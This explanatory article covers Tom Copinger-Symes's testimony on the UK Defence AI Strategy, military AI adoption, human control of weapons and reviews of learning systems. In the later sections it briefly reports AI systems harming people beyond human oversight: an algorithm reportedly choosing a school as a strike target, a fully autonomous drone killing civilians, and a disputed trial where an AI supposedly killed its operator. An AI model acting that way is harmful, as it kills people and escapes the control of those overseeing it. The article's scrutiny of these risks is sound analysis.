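# Tom Copinger-Symes on the pace of AI adoption in UK defence and the Defence AI Strategy

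## Who is Tom Copinger-Symes, and what was the Defence AI Strategy meant to do?

Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes retired from the British Army in May 2026, having spent the later part of his career on how the UK's armed forces use data and artificial intelligence (AI). From May 2022 to November 2025 he was deputy commander of UK Strategic Command (renamed Cyber & Specialist Operations Command in September 2025), which runs capabilities that the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force share, such as cyber, intelligence and digital systems. A month after he took up the post, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its Defence AI Strategy, a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the department itself. He answered questions in Parliament about military AI in September 2023 and March 2024, each time alongside a minister and a senior civil servant.

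### From the infantry to digital

Copinger-Symes was born in 1969. According to Wikipedia's *Tom Copinger-Symes*, his service began in 1992 in the Royal Green Jackets, an infantry regiment that later merged into The Rifles. He served on operations in Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. He commanded the 5th Battalion of The Rifles, then the 1st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Brigade, then Force Troops Command, a division-level command. According to the MoD's official biography, *Deputy Commander of Strategic Command*, he spent a decade working on how the Army and the department could make better use of information, both to support conventional fighting and as a weapon in its own right.

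In 2019 he became Director of Military Digitisation. According to the biography, he was responsible in that post for the Digital Strategy for Defence and for creating three things that the AI strategy later relied on: the Digital Backbone (common networks, cloud hosting and data standards), the Digital Foundry (a federation of the department's software teams) and the Defence AI Centre, or DAIC, the MoD's hub for AI development and technical advice. He later explained to MPs how the DAIC, which he had helped to build, worked.

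Copinger-Symes was promoted to lieutenant general when he moved to Strategic Command in May 2022, and in August 2023 he also became Director General Joint Force Development. His main AI-related task as deputy commander was to lead the Integration Design Authority, which was meant to make the services' systems work with one another and with those of allies. He also oversaw the command's personnel and promoted esports and gaming across the forces, partly to build digital and cyber skills.

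Before the strategy, Copinger-Symes set out his thinking in BAE Systems' *Unleashing the power of data for the military* (2021), an interview that the arms company published three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The interviewer was Mivy James, a director at the company, who asked no hostile questions. Asked why the military was pushing to use data now, he started with the threat. Vigorous competition between states had returned, he said, with Russia as his example, while digital technology was upending politics and commerce. He said better and quicker decisions had always been part of warfare, and commanders now had more data and better tools for exploiting it. Britain is a small country that gets its military mass from allies, and he also expected automation, robotics and autonomy to produce more mass from the people it had.

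Little of the conversation is about AI itself. Most of it is about finding out what data the department held, cataloguing it, making it machine-readable, and connecting sensors to weapons through the people who make decisions. He said the DAIC would depend on that wider digital ecosystem. He thought there was plenty of innovation, and saw his job as providing shared services so that it could spread instead of remaining "pinpricks of excellence". (In 2024, MPs put almost the same phrase to him as a criticism.) He ranked people first, then process, data and technology, "in that order", and worried most about people, skills and culture. He has a degree in English literature and no engineering background, and he described part of his role as turning technical talk into plain English.

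### The 2022 strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, with a foreword by the defence secretary, Ben Wallace. Jeremy Quin, then minister for defence procurement, told Parliament in *Defence AI Strategy Launch* that the aim was to modernise the forces rapidly and secure their military edge. The ministry's stated vision was to be, in AI, the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation in the world for its size. That is hard to test because the ministry did not name the organisations it was comparing itself with.

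The strategy set four objectives under its vision. The MoD would first make itself "AI ready" by training leaders and staff, recruiting specialists, changing policies that got in the way, and modernising data and computing. It would then adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage, through experiments, quick use of mature tools and longer research. Third, it would strengthen the British AI industry that serves defence and security, mainly by making the ministry's needs clearer and removing commercial barriers for suppliers. Fourth, it would shape the development of AI worldwide in favour of security, stability and democratic values. As part of this last objective, the ministry promised to consider AI risks, including existential ones, and to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts,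 welcomed the language on extreme risks.

The Defence AI Strategy defined AI broadly, as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that let machines do work normally requiring the intelligence of a person or another living thing, especially when the machines have learned the work from data. The definition covers both software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail and a weapon that picks out its own targets, so "adopting AI faster" can mean very different things. The ministry dealt with this breadth partly by dividing the technology into two categories. "AI Now" meant mature tools that needed little or no adaptation, for jobs such as logistics, maintenance, personnel management and sifting intelligence. "AI Next" meant research aimed at a decisive edge in combat, which the department's science programme would usually lead, at least at first, because the technical and policy risks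 were higher.

The ministry already counted more than 200 research and development programmes related to AI. It highlighted a trial in May 2021, on Exercise Spring Storm, which it called the first use of AI on a British Army operation. Soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help plan their operations. The ministry reported that the engine saved significant planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's. It gave no figures, so the trial is stronger evidence of interest in AI than of how well the engine performed.

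Many of the strategy's promises concerned the same foundations that Copinger-Symes had talked about in 2021. The ministry promised to write an AI skills framework, look at extra pay for specialists, appoint a head of the AI profession and require all senior leaders to understand the basics. It set no dates for these, but said it would provide secure cloud hosting by the end of 2022 for data classified Secret and by 2024 for data above Secret.

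The ministry said there was "no single overall owner" for AI in defence. It divided the work as follows.

| Body | Its job under the strategy |
| --- | --- |
| MoD head office | Sets AI policy and capability targets, and directs some key programmes |
| Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) | A policy unit within head office, created in 2018, which writes the rules on ethics, risk and use |
| Defence AI Centre (DAIC) | Leads on research and technical matters, offers shared tools and expertise, and delivers projects that cut across the services |
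| Strategic Command | Makes AI systems work together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace |
| The services and other budget holders | Choose the AI that suits their own needs and do most of the delivery |

The DAIC reached its first working stage in April 2022, and Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced in July that it was operational under its first chief, Air Commodore David Rowland. Its parent organisations are Defence Digital, the digital arm of Strategic Command; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory; and the Future Capability Group of the MoD's equipment-buying agency. Its declared aims were to champion AI across the department, enable local teams to adopt it through common services and advice, and innovate by building and scaling its own projects. Projects that teams showed one another that May included uncrewed ground vehicles, language software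 for defence problems, and drones that could navigate to a target more covertly.

MPs found the arrangement confusing. In the transcript of the Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, asked who was in charge. James Cartlidge, by then the procurement minister, replied that the defence secretary was ultimately responsible and that Paul Lincoln, the MoD's second permanent secretary (its second most senior civil servant), ran AI from day to day. Lincoln described a hub and spokes, in which the centre set policy and standards and each budget holder worked to its own requirements. He also listed two other senior figures, the deputy chief of the defence staff for military capability and the chief information officer. Neither man named Copinger-Symes. Copinger-Symes could offer shared services and had a say in how systems fitted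 together, but the strategy left most decisions about what to adopt, and when, to the budget holders, so outside his own command he could more easily encourage faster adoption than order it.

### "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible"

Alongside the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a shorter policy statement on how it would carry the strategy out. "Ambitious" meant that policy should enable adoption rather than constrain it, and that officials should not reject ideas at the planning stage. The ministry compared AI with electricity, in that people planning a major system start from what they want it to do, and engineers deal with the electrical hazards along the way. The comparison slightly understates the risks of AI, since the ministry's own list of challenges includes systems that behave unpredictably in new surroundings or as they learn.

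Safety was to come from the rules and regulators that already governed dangerous military activity. For weapons, the statement required "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard of human control that varies with the system and its use. Five ethical principles, which applied to everything from office software to weapons, supplied the rest:

1. Human-centricity: the MoD must weigh a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life, and "people" includes civilians and the targets of military action.
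2. Responsibility: humans remain accountable for what a system does, and nobody may deploy it until it is clear who answers for it and how they control it.
3. Understanding: those who use a system must know enough about it for their role, and the MoD must be able to audit the system or its outputs even where the inner workings are hard to explain.
4. Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them, including any that emerge as a system learns or moves to a new setting.
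5. Reliability: a system must perform as designed, within limits that the MoD keeps under review, and must be secure against attack.

The ministry drew these up with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts and other interested parties. It also took advice from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of academics, officials, industry figures and campaigners. The panel could not make decisions, and the ministry said the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

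The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *JSP 936 Part 1*, set out to turn the principles into working practice, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still treats them as the basis of policy. In December 2023, however, a House of Lords committee had already concluded that reality fell short of the aspirations, Computer Weekly reported.

The three-word phrase is the ministry's, not Copinger-Symes's. When he gave evidence to that Lords committee, he spoke several times of systems being safe and responsible, which is close to the official wording but omits its first term. Lincoln quoted the full title and read out part of the fifth principle. The title did not come up at the Commons hearing six months later.

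### The public record

Most of Copinger-Symes's public statements about military AI come from those two hearings. The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) is the transcript of the first, a session on 7 September 2023 about autonomous weapons, law and ethics. The committee asks anyone who uses the transcript to make clear that neither members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct it. The Commons session, on 19 March 2024, dealt more with skills, procurement and industry. Quin, who had launched the strategy as minister, was one of the MPs asking questions.

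At both hearings Copinger-Symes sat beside Cartlidge and Lincoln, and the three often finished one another's answers, so the minister's words can easily be mistaken for his. The Lords chairman invited him and Lincoln to speak up freely, "under the guidance of the Minister, obviously". Officials who appear before select committees speak on behalf of ministers, and a serving officer like Copinger-Symes would not normally attack his own department's policy there. His defence of the strategy is therefore weaker evidence than his admissions, such as when he told MPs that the department was short of skills.

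His interviews are less structured, but the hosts were friendly. One host, BAE Systems, sells to the MoD. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which makes military drones, sponsored the podcast that the Defense & Aerospace Report recorded with him. Its published description mentions the need to adapt more rapidly and "getting the AI balance right in warfighting", but does not include his view of where that balance lay. According to a description of another podcast by the Army Benevolent Fund, a soldiers' charity, he argued that AI would make the forces more efficient and productive, and that analysis, automation and autonomy together deliver "precision, speed and mass". These descriptions show his themes, but not the reasoning behind them.

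DSEI's speaker page, *Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, also lists him on two panels about recruiting and keeping skilled people at the London arms fair in September 2025, towards the end of his service. The speakers' agency JLA now offers him for talks on subjects that include AI and leadership in *Tom Copinger-Symes*, a profile written to win bookings.

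## Why did he think the armed forces had to adopt AI faster?

Copinger-Symes argued that the armed forces had to adopt AI as fast as law and ethics allowed because they were competing with hostile states and armed groups. AI is dual-use, meaning that much the same code and hardware serve civilians and soldiers, so these adversaries can get hold of it too. In his view, any lead would be temporary and the competition would never end.

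He held an early version of this view before the AI strategy existed. In *Digital Disruption*, a speech to a Strategic Command conference, Copinger-Symes (2020) warned that many small autonomous machines could outpace and outfight Britain's few large, "exquisite" ships, aircraft and vehicles. He expected the threat from terrorist groups as well as rival states. He said that a disruptive age "does not reward timidity" and that defence had plenty of inventions but an "innovation adoption" problem. If rivals can buy much the same technology, an invention brings little advantage until the forces use it.

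### "No whistle calls time on this"

He made the argument most fully to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023, when Lord Fairfax asked about armed groups that might use autonomous weapons. Cartlidge answered first, citing an example from the Defence AI Strategy in which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate in 2018 with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. The chairman, Lord Lisvane, then said that a plant that makes weapons-grade plutonium is visible from space, whereas somebody could be developing AI for sinister ends in a garage in Wimbledon.

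Copinger-Symes called the spread of these technologies "profound". He said the armed forces' job was to stop such groups from gaining a lead, or to win it back if they did. Sensors had made it harder to hide, he said, and people would find new ways to evade them. "No whistle calls time on this and counts the score," he said. He concluded that Britain had to act responsibly but "as fast as we possibly can".

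Lisvane's comparison adds a step that Copinger-Symes left out of his argument. Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the materials. If they cannot do that with AI, they have to stay ahead of whoever else has it. But the garage example fits simple AI better than the most advanced kind. Six months earlier, Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House told the same AI in Weapons Systems Committee that highly advanced systems need computing power, money and people that only a handful of companies have. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described American export controls meant to keep key technologies from China. The dual-use argument is therefore strongest for cheap drones and commercial software, which are the hardest to keep from others.

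Much of this was also the ministry's case. Cartlidge told the Lords that defence had to buy faster or "lose the competitive edge". Copinger-Symes put more weight on the idea that nobody wins for good. Asked whether the ministry was working on defences against autonomous weapons, he said it was, that existing defences would help, and that "it is a race". He used the word "race" again in The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting ‘hunt forward’ operations*, an interview about cyber operations from the same month, and added that anyone not copying others was probably going backwards. He also doubted that either side in an even fight could hold lasting supremacy in the air or in cyberspace, and thought the realistic aim was superiority for long enough to do a particular job.

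Unlike a race, the contest he described to the Lords has no finishing line. That is always a reason for a ministry to adopt AI faster, but it gives the ministry no way to tell when it is moving fast enough.

### The exchange with Lord Houghton

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, worried that the rules would hold Britain back. He said most of the evidence the committee had heard was about legal, ethical or technical hurdles. Some witnesses thought it impossible to simulate everything AI systems might do, and some systems might start to learn only once fully deployed. He argued that the greatest benefit would come from using them at the greatest risk. He feared that Britain would "run scared" of the technology while its opponents, many of them non-state groups, ignored such scruples, and he asked whether the committee should recommend some slack in the regulations.

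Copinger-Symes said that soldiers learn law and ethics from their first day, and that the only lesson a junior officer may not delegate is the one on the law of armed conflict. He added that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, "does not ask us to lose". He regarded winning as part of the legal framework and intended to give the forces the best tools to do it.

He was right that the law allows for military necessity alongside proportionality and humanity, as Lincoln had just told the committee. But it also forbids some methods that might help a side win, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. His claim is therefore safest if it means only that a state can obey the law and still win. At the Defence Sub-Committee in March 2024, the MP Richard Drax followed up by asking what would happen if an enemy used AI in a way that Britain thought unethical and it worked extremely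 well. Cartlidge replied that Britain had beaten barbarous opponents before without copying them. That is true, but it is weak evidence about a war fought with AI.

Houghton's technical worry was harder to answer. Copinger-Symes had told the Lords earlier in the session that the ministry was looking at how to do field checks on weapons that learn during use, and was "probably not there yet". In his reply to Houghton he moved from the rules to procurement. He said that on operations, units debrief after every mission and change what they do next time. He wanted procurement at home to work the same way, by failing fast, learning and going again. He wanted to speed things up by changing how the ministry bought and learned, and did not propose changing the law.

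He returned to this in front of MPs, after Mark Francois quoted a phrase of James Mattis, a former US defence secretary, about acting at the "speed of relevance". Copinger-Symes replied that for the forces this meant "keeping up with and getting ahead of the adversary", as well as keeping up with small companies. He saw two reasons for hope. Almost every large business was trying to adopt agile working, a method from software development in which teams release something small, see how it does and revise it, so the forces had plenty of lessons to borrow. Soldiers also worked like this already on operations, where they make mistakes, learn quickly and take good ideas from people of any rank.

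He then asked why, if so, the organisation was taking so long to do the same. He called the resemblance to operations "really good news" but did not explain the delay. Cartlidge had offered part of an explanation earlier in the hearing, when he said that a live war puts constant pressure on people to upgrade and that back-office projects might not move as fast. A patrol that repeats a mistake may suffer the consequences the next day, while a procurement team may not find out for years. The speed of units in the field is therefore weak evidence that a ministry in peacetime can match it, though it does show that the people concerned are capable of it.

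After he left the post, he continued to stress learning faster than an opponent. The show notes to *Sir Tom Copinger-Symes, Former Deputy Commander of UK’s Cyber & Specialist Command* (2026), a podcast from the software vendor Second Front, open with the line that to win the next fight "we have to outlearn first", though the wording may be the host's.

### What he took from Ukraine

Copinger-Symes was careful about drawing lessons from the war in Ukraine. He told The Record that, as his superior General Sir Jim Hockenhull liked to say, anyone who squints hard enough can learn whatever lesson they want. He added that cyber leaders, himself included, were more prone to this than most. The warning is fair, because the lessons he drew suited his command.

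One of his reasons concerned hiding from sensors. He told the Lords that Ukraine had shown how hard this is, but he expected deception to adapt, so he did not think better sensors would be decisive. When Lisvane brought up disguised targets in the war, Copinger-Symes suggested using generative AI to produce pictures of an enemy tank in many landscapes and types of camouflage, then training recognition software on them so that it would recognise disguised tanks more often. He admitted that he had not tried it.

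A second lesson was that the forces must work with industry all the time. In the interview he described how companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft had helped move Ukrainian data out of Kyiv and into secure cloud storage, which he compared to de Gaulle leaving Paris with gold and state papers. He said Microsoft gathers far more data on cyber threats than the ministry does. He also said that a company that sells a tank largely hands it over, whereas in cyber the two sides work together "literally the whole time". He told MPs that integration with industry was "one of the big lessons from Ukraine", and that without common systems the forces would be "atomised and incoherent". His evidence came from cyber defence and data storage, and it applies to AI only because AI needs the same data, cloud services and suppliers.

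The most vivid example of speed at the hearings came from the minister, Cartlidge, who told MPs about a small British company that sent drones to Ukraine, heard back from their users and improved them within days. He called it his most uplifting experience in the job and used it to argue for spiral development, in which the forces field a usable system early and keep improving it.

Britain has since gained a more direct way to learn from the war. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an August 2026 agreement made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so that it can train military systems on battlefield data.

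According to podcast descriptions, he spoke to the Defense & Aerospace Report in December 2023 about "relearning timeless lessons" from Ukraine and how the nature of advantage was changing. He also discussed how cutting bureaucracy from large programmes such as AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, could deter an enemy as powerfully as new equipment. On that view, speed is valuable in itself because a rival who sees allies building quickly may be deterred.

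In the April 2024 Army Benevolent Fund episode, he credited analysis, automation and autonomy with "precision, speed and mass". He probably meant that software that analyses data finds the right target, automation shortens the work between finding and acting, and autonomous machines give a small force more numbers. The point about numbers matches what he had said in 2021 about getting more mass from the same number of people.

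Other evidence supports his argument about mass more than his argument about precision. Boulanin told the Lords that military planners usually claim five benefits for autonomous weapons. These are precision, speed, mass, reach and persistence, so Copinger-Symes's list of the first three was conventional military thinking. At the same session Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, said that nobody had yet demonstrated the promised gains in accuracy. Cole and Wilkinson have since observed that cheap, precise systems that use AI let much smaller militaries hold their own in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, which is close to what Copinger-Symes predicted in 2020.

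He did not think machines alone would decide a war. The charity quotes him as saying that turning victories in battle into victory in war is "fundamentally about INFORMATION". In the Record interview, he gave President Zelensky's communication with the world as the example, and said that armies win battles but nations win wars.

### Fast compared with whom, and at what risk?

Copinger-Symes gave neither hearing a measure of where Britain stood against its adversaries. When the MP Sarah Atherton asked him which part of AI British defence did really well compared with its allies, he predicted that the earliest impact would probably come in sifting intelligence data, where Britain had "a good history from Bletchley onwards", and said it would "have to be really good" at cyber-security. Cartlidge told the Lords that there was some intelligence about Russian use of AI, but otherwise relied on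 a "strong presumption" that Russia was investing. Better evidence may have been secret, but the two men asked Parliament to accept that Britain must hurry without showing publicly how far ahead or behind it was.

Later reporting supports the presumption. In June 2026 Reuters' *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare* quoted a senior Ukrainian air defence commander who was concerned that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the planning of each strike. Danylo Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief, also wants to make decisions faster than the enemy. But he told Gatopoulos and Arhirova, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, that full integration across the battlefield might still be several years away, which suggests that urgency alone does not remove the obstacles,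 even for a country fighting for survival. In London, the current head of the armed forces still argued for speed in 2026, warning that Britain would lose if it fell behind, City AM's *UK defence chief* reported.

Fast adoption also differs from effective adoption. Afina told the Lords that technology companies were releasing AI before they had tested it properly, and she argued for "slow AI", which would leave time to test it and build in legal and ethical standards. Lisvane thought this "pie in the sky", because developers have no interest in slowing down. Boulanin noted that armed forces are slower than companies partly by design, since they have to put new weapons through legal review and worry more about failure. This makes it harder to bring agile methods from business into defence. Cartlidge favoured fielding a system that meets perhaps 70 per cent of the requirement and improving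 it in service. That approach suits a supply drone much better than a targeting aid, whose missing 30 per cent may include the ability to detect its own errors. Copinger-Symes accepted some of this when he said that troops will not use kit they do not trust.

The most serious difficulty with his argument is that every side can reason the same way. Ovink warned the Lords that AI might speed up analysis and leave leaders less time to decide, increasing tension and misunderstanding, "including, of particular concern to my office, between nuclear weapon states". If each government speeds up because it expects its rival to, each has less time to check whether an alarm is false. Boulanin feared a race to the bottom in which some states field unsafe systems "just because they feel the urge to keep up", raising the risk of escalation and of harm to civilians. Neither man thought Britain could solve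 this by slowing down on its own. Ovink said that the world had stepped back from arms races before, and he would not call this one inevitable.

When Drax asked which equipment programmes would not benefit from AI, Copinger-Symes named nuclear weapons as the obvious area for caution, for practical as well as ethical reasons. He also said that, as a matter of principle, a human should be involved "quite close" to any decision to kill. He mostly asked for faster buying, updating and learning, which suggests he wanted a faster institution more than faster decisions to fire. A ministry can improve its software every week without giving commanders less time to think.

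He did not keep to this distinction, though it is a good one. "Precision, speed and mass" is about fighting as well as buying, and he had been recommending quicker military decisions since 2021. Human oversight helps only if the person has time and sound information. Cole and Wilkinson cite an American strike on a school in the Iran war, in which an algorithm reportedly picked the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it missed the error. British restraint also does not bind anyone else. They write that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

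## How far did he think military AI should go, and what did "safe and responsible" require?

Copinger-Symes mainly recommended to Parliament AI software that finds things, such as submarines or patterns in intelligence reports, rather than autonomous drones. He said that such systems had to be safe and responsible. When peers asked how the ministry would ensure this, he admitted to several gaps.

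### The jobs he had in mind

He put intelligence sifting and cyber security first among the uses of AI he described to the Defence Sub-Committee. On intelligence, he repeated a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that the clue was in the name "artificial intelligence". He stressed cyber security because he saw the threat "going up day by day".

For AUKUS, he said the most obvious use was finding an adversary's submarines. AI tools would search very large amounts of data for the few traces a submarine leaves in the ocean. Cartlidge added that the three allies were trying out a common AI framework on the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft. Copinger-Symes liked that example because it began with a real problem, and the allies could build shared data standards from there.

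His one example from a live operation was the 2023 evacuation from Sudan. He told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the forces had worked with industry to use commercially available tools to look for safe places to move people to and for gatherings of civilians. Lord Triesman had asked which AI systems the ministry used in targeting, and whether it compared them with human-operated ones. Copinger-Symes replied that the military systems, mostly for recognition tasks, were still "in the upper ends of research and development". He said the ministry was comparing them, as they developed, with "the old-fashioned system of having 10 imagery analysts looking at the same thing", but he gave no results.

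The Sudan case shows that the forces would use recognition software on operations before their own was ready. It provides little evidence of how accurate such software would be in choosing targets, though the technical task is similar, since the same software can find a crowd whether the user wants to protect it or attack it.

His ambitions for AI went beyond these modest examples. He told MPs that, apart from the nuclear programme and cases that raised ethical problems, he could think of few equipment programmes that would not benefit from AI.

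### What the two words meant

Copinger-Symes usually said "safe" and "responsible" together, but he once explained the difference to the Lords. A safe system does what it is meant to do and will not harm the sailor operating it. A responsible one complies with the five ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. A weapon could therefore be safe in his sense but still unacceptable to use, for instance because it works exactly as designed and kills too many bystanders. The people exposed to its effects have to rely on the ethical principles and the law for protection.

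"Responsible" is also harder to test, because somebody has to turn a broad principle into checks that a project can pass or fail. When the Bishop of Coventry asked how the ministry did this, Lincoln said it was writing a department-wide rulebook that would require developers to analyse the hazards of using AI in each system. The rulebook was still in draft when Copinger-Symes vouched for the standard in September 2023, and the ministry published it the following year.

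He also had a practical argument for safety. Lord Hamilton brought up a newspaper story about an American AI system that had supposedly killed its operator in a trial, which the Americans denied, and asked what the ministry would do in such a case. Copinger-Symes did not know about the incident, but said the forces would stop using all similar systems until an inquiry had found the cause, because troops who had lost trust in equipment would refuse to use it.

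This gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to insist on safety. But it works best for faults that users can see and that hurt them. A crew soon notices a gun that jams, but an operator may never learn that a recognition system was wrong about a building many miles away, and may go on trusting it. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school in Iran in which the problem was reportedly an error that human overseers failed to catch, and more trust would not have helped.

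Lord Clement-Jones was surprised to hear Lincoln say that the ministry treated AI as it would any other technology. Copinger-Symes was more careful, saying that he wanted to avoid sounding complacent and that the ministry constantly had to check whether its existing processes were good enough for AI.

Three months later the Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, which concluded that the ministry's aspirations had not lived up to reality. It found that testing an autonomous weapon against every situation it might meet may be impossible, and called for testing standards. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government agreed that testing must be rigorous. It called its processes "robust and effective" and promised to review them as its understanding matured. It also accepted that a model may need retraining and retesting when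 its surroundings change. This limits what "safe" can mean, because the ministry can show that a system works as intended only in conditions like those it has tested. Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for mandatory testing in October 2026, so they evidently did not think the promised reviews were enough.

### A tank in the wrong landscape

Lord Mitchell asked how the ministry got unbiased and representative data to train its systems. Copinger-Symes said that anyone teaching a machine to recognise a cat can draw on the whole internet. The ministry has far fewer pictures of an enemy tank, and they come mostly from places where the forces have operated or intelligence work has focused. The software learns from everything in a picture, including the trees, so if nearly all the pictures show the tank against a dark-green European background, it may not recognise the same tank in a desert,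 a jungle or the Arctic.

He proposed synthetic data, meaning artificially generated examples, as the remedy. The AI-made tank pictures he suggested for seeing through camouflage would also supply the missing landscapes, and the ministry would train the software on both these and real pictures.

Lincoln added that the ministry could also look for commercial data on civilian vehicles, so that the software could tell them apart from military ones. This matters because the software could harm civilians by mistaking a bus for a tank, as well as harm the forces by missing a tank. Copinger-Symes talked about missed tanks, but the legal duty to distinguish between military and civilian targets is about mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones.

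Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, later returned to the example. He said synthetic data was not a complete solution, because the people who create it bring in their own biases and a generative model may have learned from biased data. He asked whether it was almost impossible to get rid of bias altogether. "I think you are absolutely right," Copinger-Symes replied. He said the ministry could control for "the biases we know about", and that bias was a risk to manage like any other.

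His answer was honest, but it considerably weakens his remedy. The missing deserts in his example are a bias that someone has already spotted. A generator trained on very few images of this tank in snow has to extrapolate how it looks there, and software trained on the results will learn any errors. Synthetic images can therefore give a system more to learn from, but they are poor evidence that it works. If the ministry tests the software on images from the same generator, it may pass despite those errors. Real photographs from the new setting would reveal them, but a shortage of such photographs was the reason for using synthetic data.

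The Lords also warned that the ministry may not be able to inspect the data behind a model supplied by an outside company. That could apply to commercial tools like those the forces used in Sudan. The UK Government replied that its teams would "examine options" for contracts that make suppliers disclose the model, its data and how they trained it, but it did not commit to requiring this. Britain has since gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training. That should help with the shortage of real images, but these images also come from a European war, so they will do less to correct the skew that worried Copinger-Symes.

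### Weapons that go on learning

Before a new weapon enters service, the ministry must carry out an Article 36 review, a legal check required by a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers and other specialists at the ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham assess whether the weapon can do its intended job properly and whether international law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. This suits weapons that don't change after the review, but a system that keeps learning in the field may come to differ from the version they assessed.

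When the Bishop of Coventry raised such weapons, Lincoln said that the ministry was not in this position yet, but that a weapon would have to go through the review again if machine learning led it to do something substantially different. Copinger-Symes agreed, saying it would go through "exactly the same cycle" to check that it was still safe and responsible.

The bishop then asked how long a review took. Copinger-Symes said they would have to come back to him, and Lincoln said it varied from case to case. Later in the session, Cartlidge passed on a note from officials saying that an urgent requirement could go through very quickly, while a complex weapon could take far longer. He said he was not sure the ministry had any data on average times.

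Copinger-Symes described field checks as "probably not there yet". Such checks would let the ministry assess a learning system where it was being used instead of bringing it home.

The time a review takes matters because he also wanted the forces to learn from every mission and change what they did on the next. If a review takes three months and a weapon's behaviour changes noticeably every week, the weapon must either stop learning or spend most of its life in a state no lawyer has reviewed. A quick check in the field would help if somebody noticed the change, but gradual changes are difficult to notice. The ministry could also freeze the software before deployment, retrain it at home on data from the field, and review each new version. That would be slower and would lose some of the advantage Lord Houghton hoped to gain from systems that learn once deployed. Copinger-Symes did not say which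 approach he preferred.

Browne asked whether a "black box", a system whose own builders do not understand what goes on inside it, could pass a review at all. Lincoln answered that people had to understand how the weapon operated and that it had to be reliable, with safe and repeatable steps, but he did not say whether a black box could pass.

In their report, the Lords asked the government to show Parliament that it could review weapons that keep learning, and to set thresholds for when a new review is needed. The government replied that another review "would be appropriate" after an update that materially changed the weapon, and that the process would have to adapt to learning systems, but it named no threshold. Copinger-Symes's assurance about learning weapons was the least supported of those he gave, and five months after the hearing the government had added little to what he had admitted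 there.

### How close is "quite close"?

He gave his clearest limits to MPs in March 2024. On nuclear weapons, he said the ministry would have to be "very thoughtful" about AI. Lincoln then went further and said the ministry was not using AI in nuclear weapons systems, but neither man promised that it never would. The Lords had asked the government to lead an international effort to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. The government instead repeated its promise to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Both that wording and "very thoughtful" leave room for some use of AI.

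His other limit was that a human should be involved "quite close" to the decision to kill. He did not say whether "close" meant close in time, or whether a person should approve each attack.

The ministry's official standard is context-appropriate human involvement. At the Lords hearing, Cartlidge and Lincoln used Phalanx, a Royal Navy gun, as an example. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes it as one of many air defence systems that respond to incoming missiles or aircraft faster than a person could. People program the gun in advance with the kinds of target it may engage. A commanding officer who sees a threat decides to switch it on, and it can then select and shoot at those targets without anyone approving each shot. Cartlidge argued that because people set the limits and turn the gun on, it is not "fully autonomous" and complies with international law.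 Lincoln said that people are involved throughout a weapon's life, from design and policy to the rules of engagement.

Lord Fairfax described a scenario in which 100,000 small drones attack Britain and a human releases a swarm of British drones, which then decide for themselves how to fight. Cartlidge said this was entirely theoretical but would arguably be acceptable with tightly drawn parameters. So under the official standard, the last human decision may come before the weapon encounters its target.

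That is reasonable when the target is a missile and there are only seconds to react. But Copinger-Symes was talking about killing people, and there his "quite close" seems stricter than the official standard. The government made a similar distinction in its reply to the Lords, saying that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would, but it set no minimum for either.

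The government also refused to define a fully autonomous weapon. The Lords had proposed using the term for a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, but the government said campaigners and other states would treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban. Without a definition, it is hard to check Cartlidge's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to have any. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Killing By Code*, calls the ministry's standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is too harsh, since the standard does rule out a weapon that activates itself. But nobody outside the ministry can tell how early in a weapon's life the last human decision may come.

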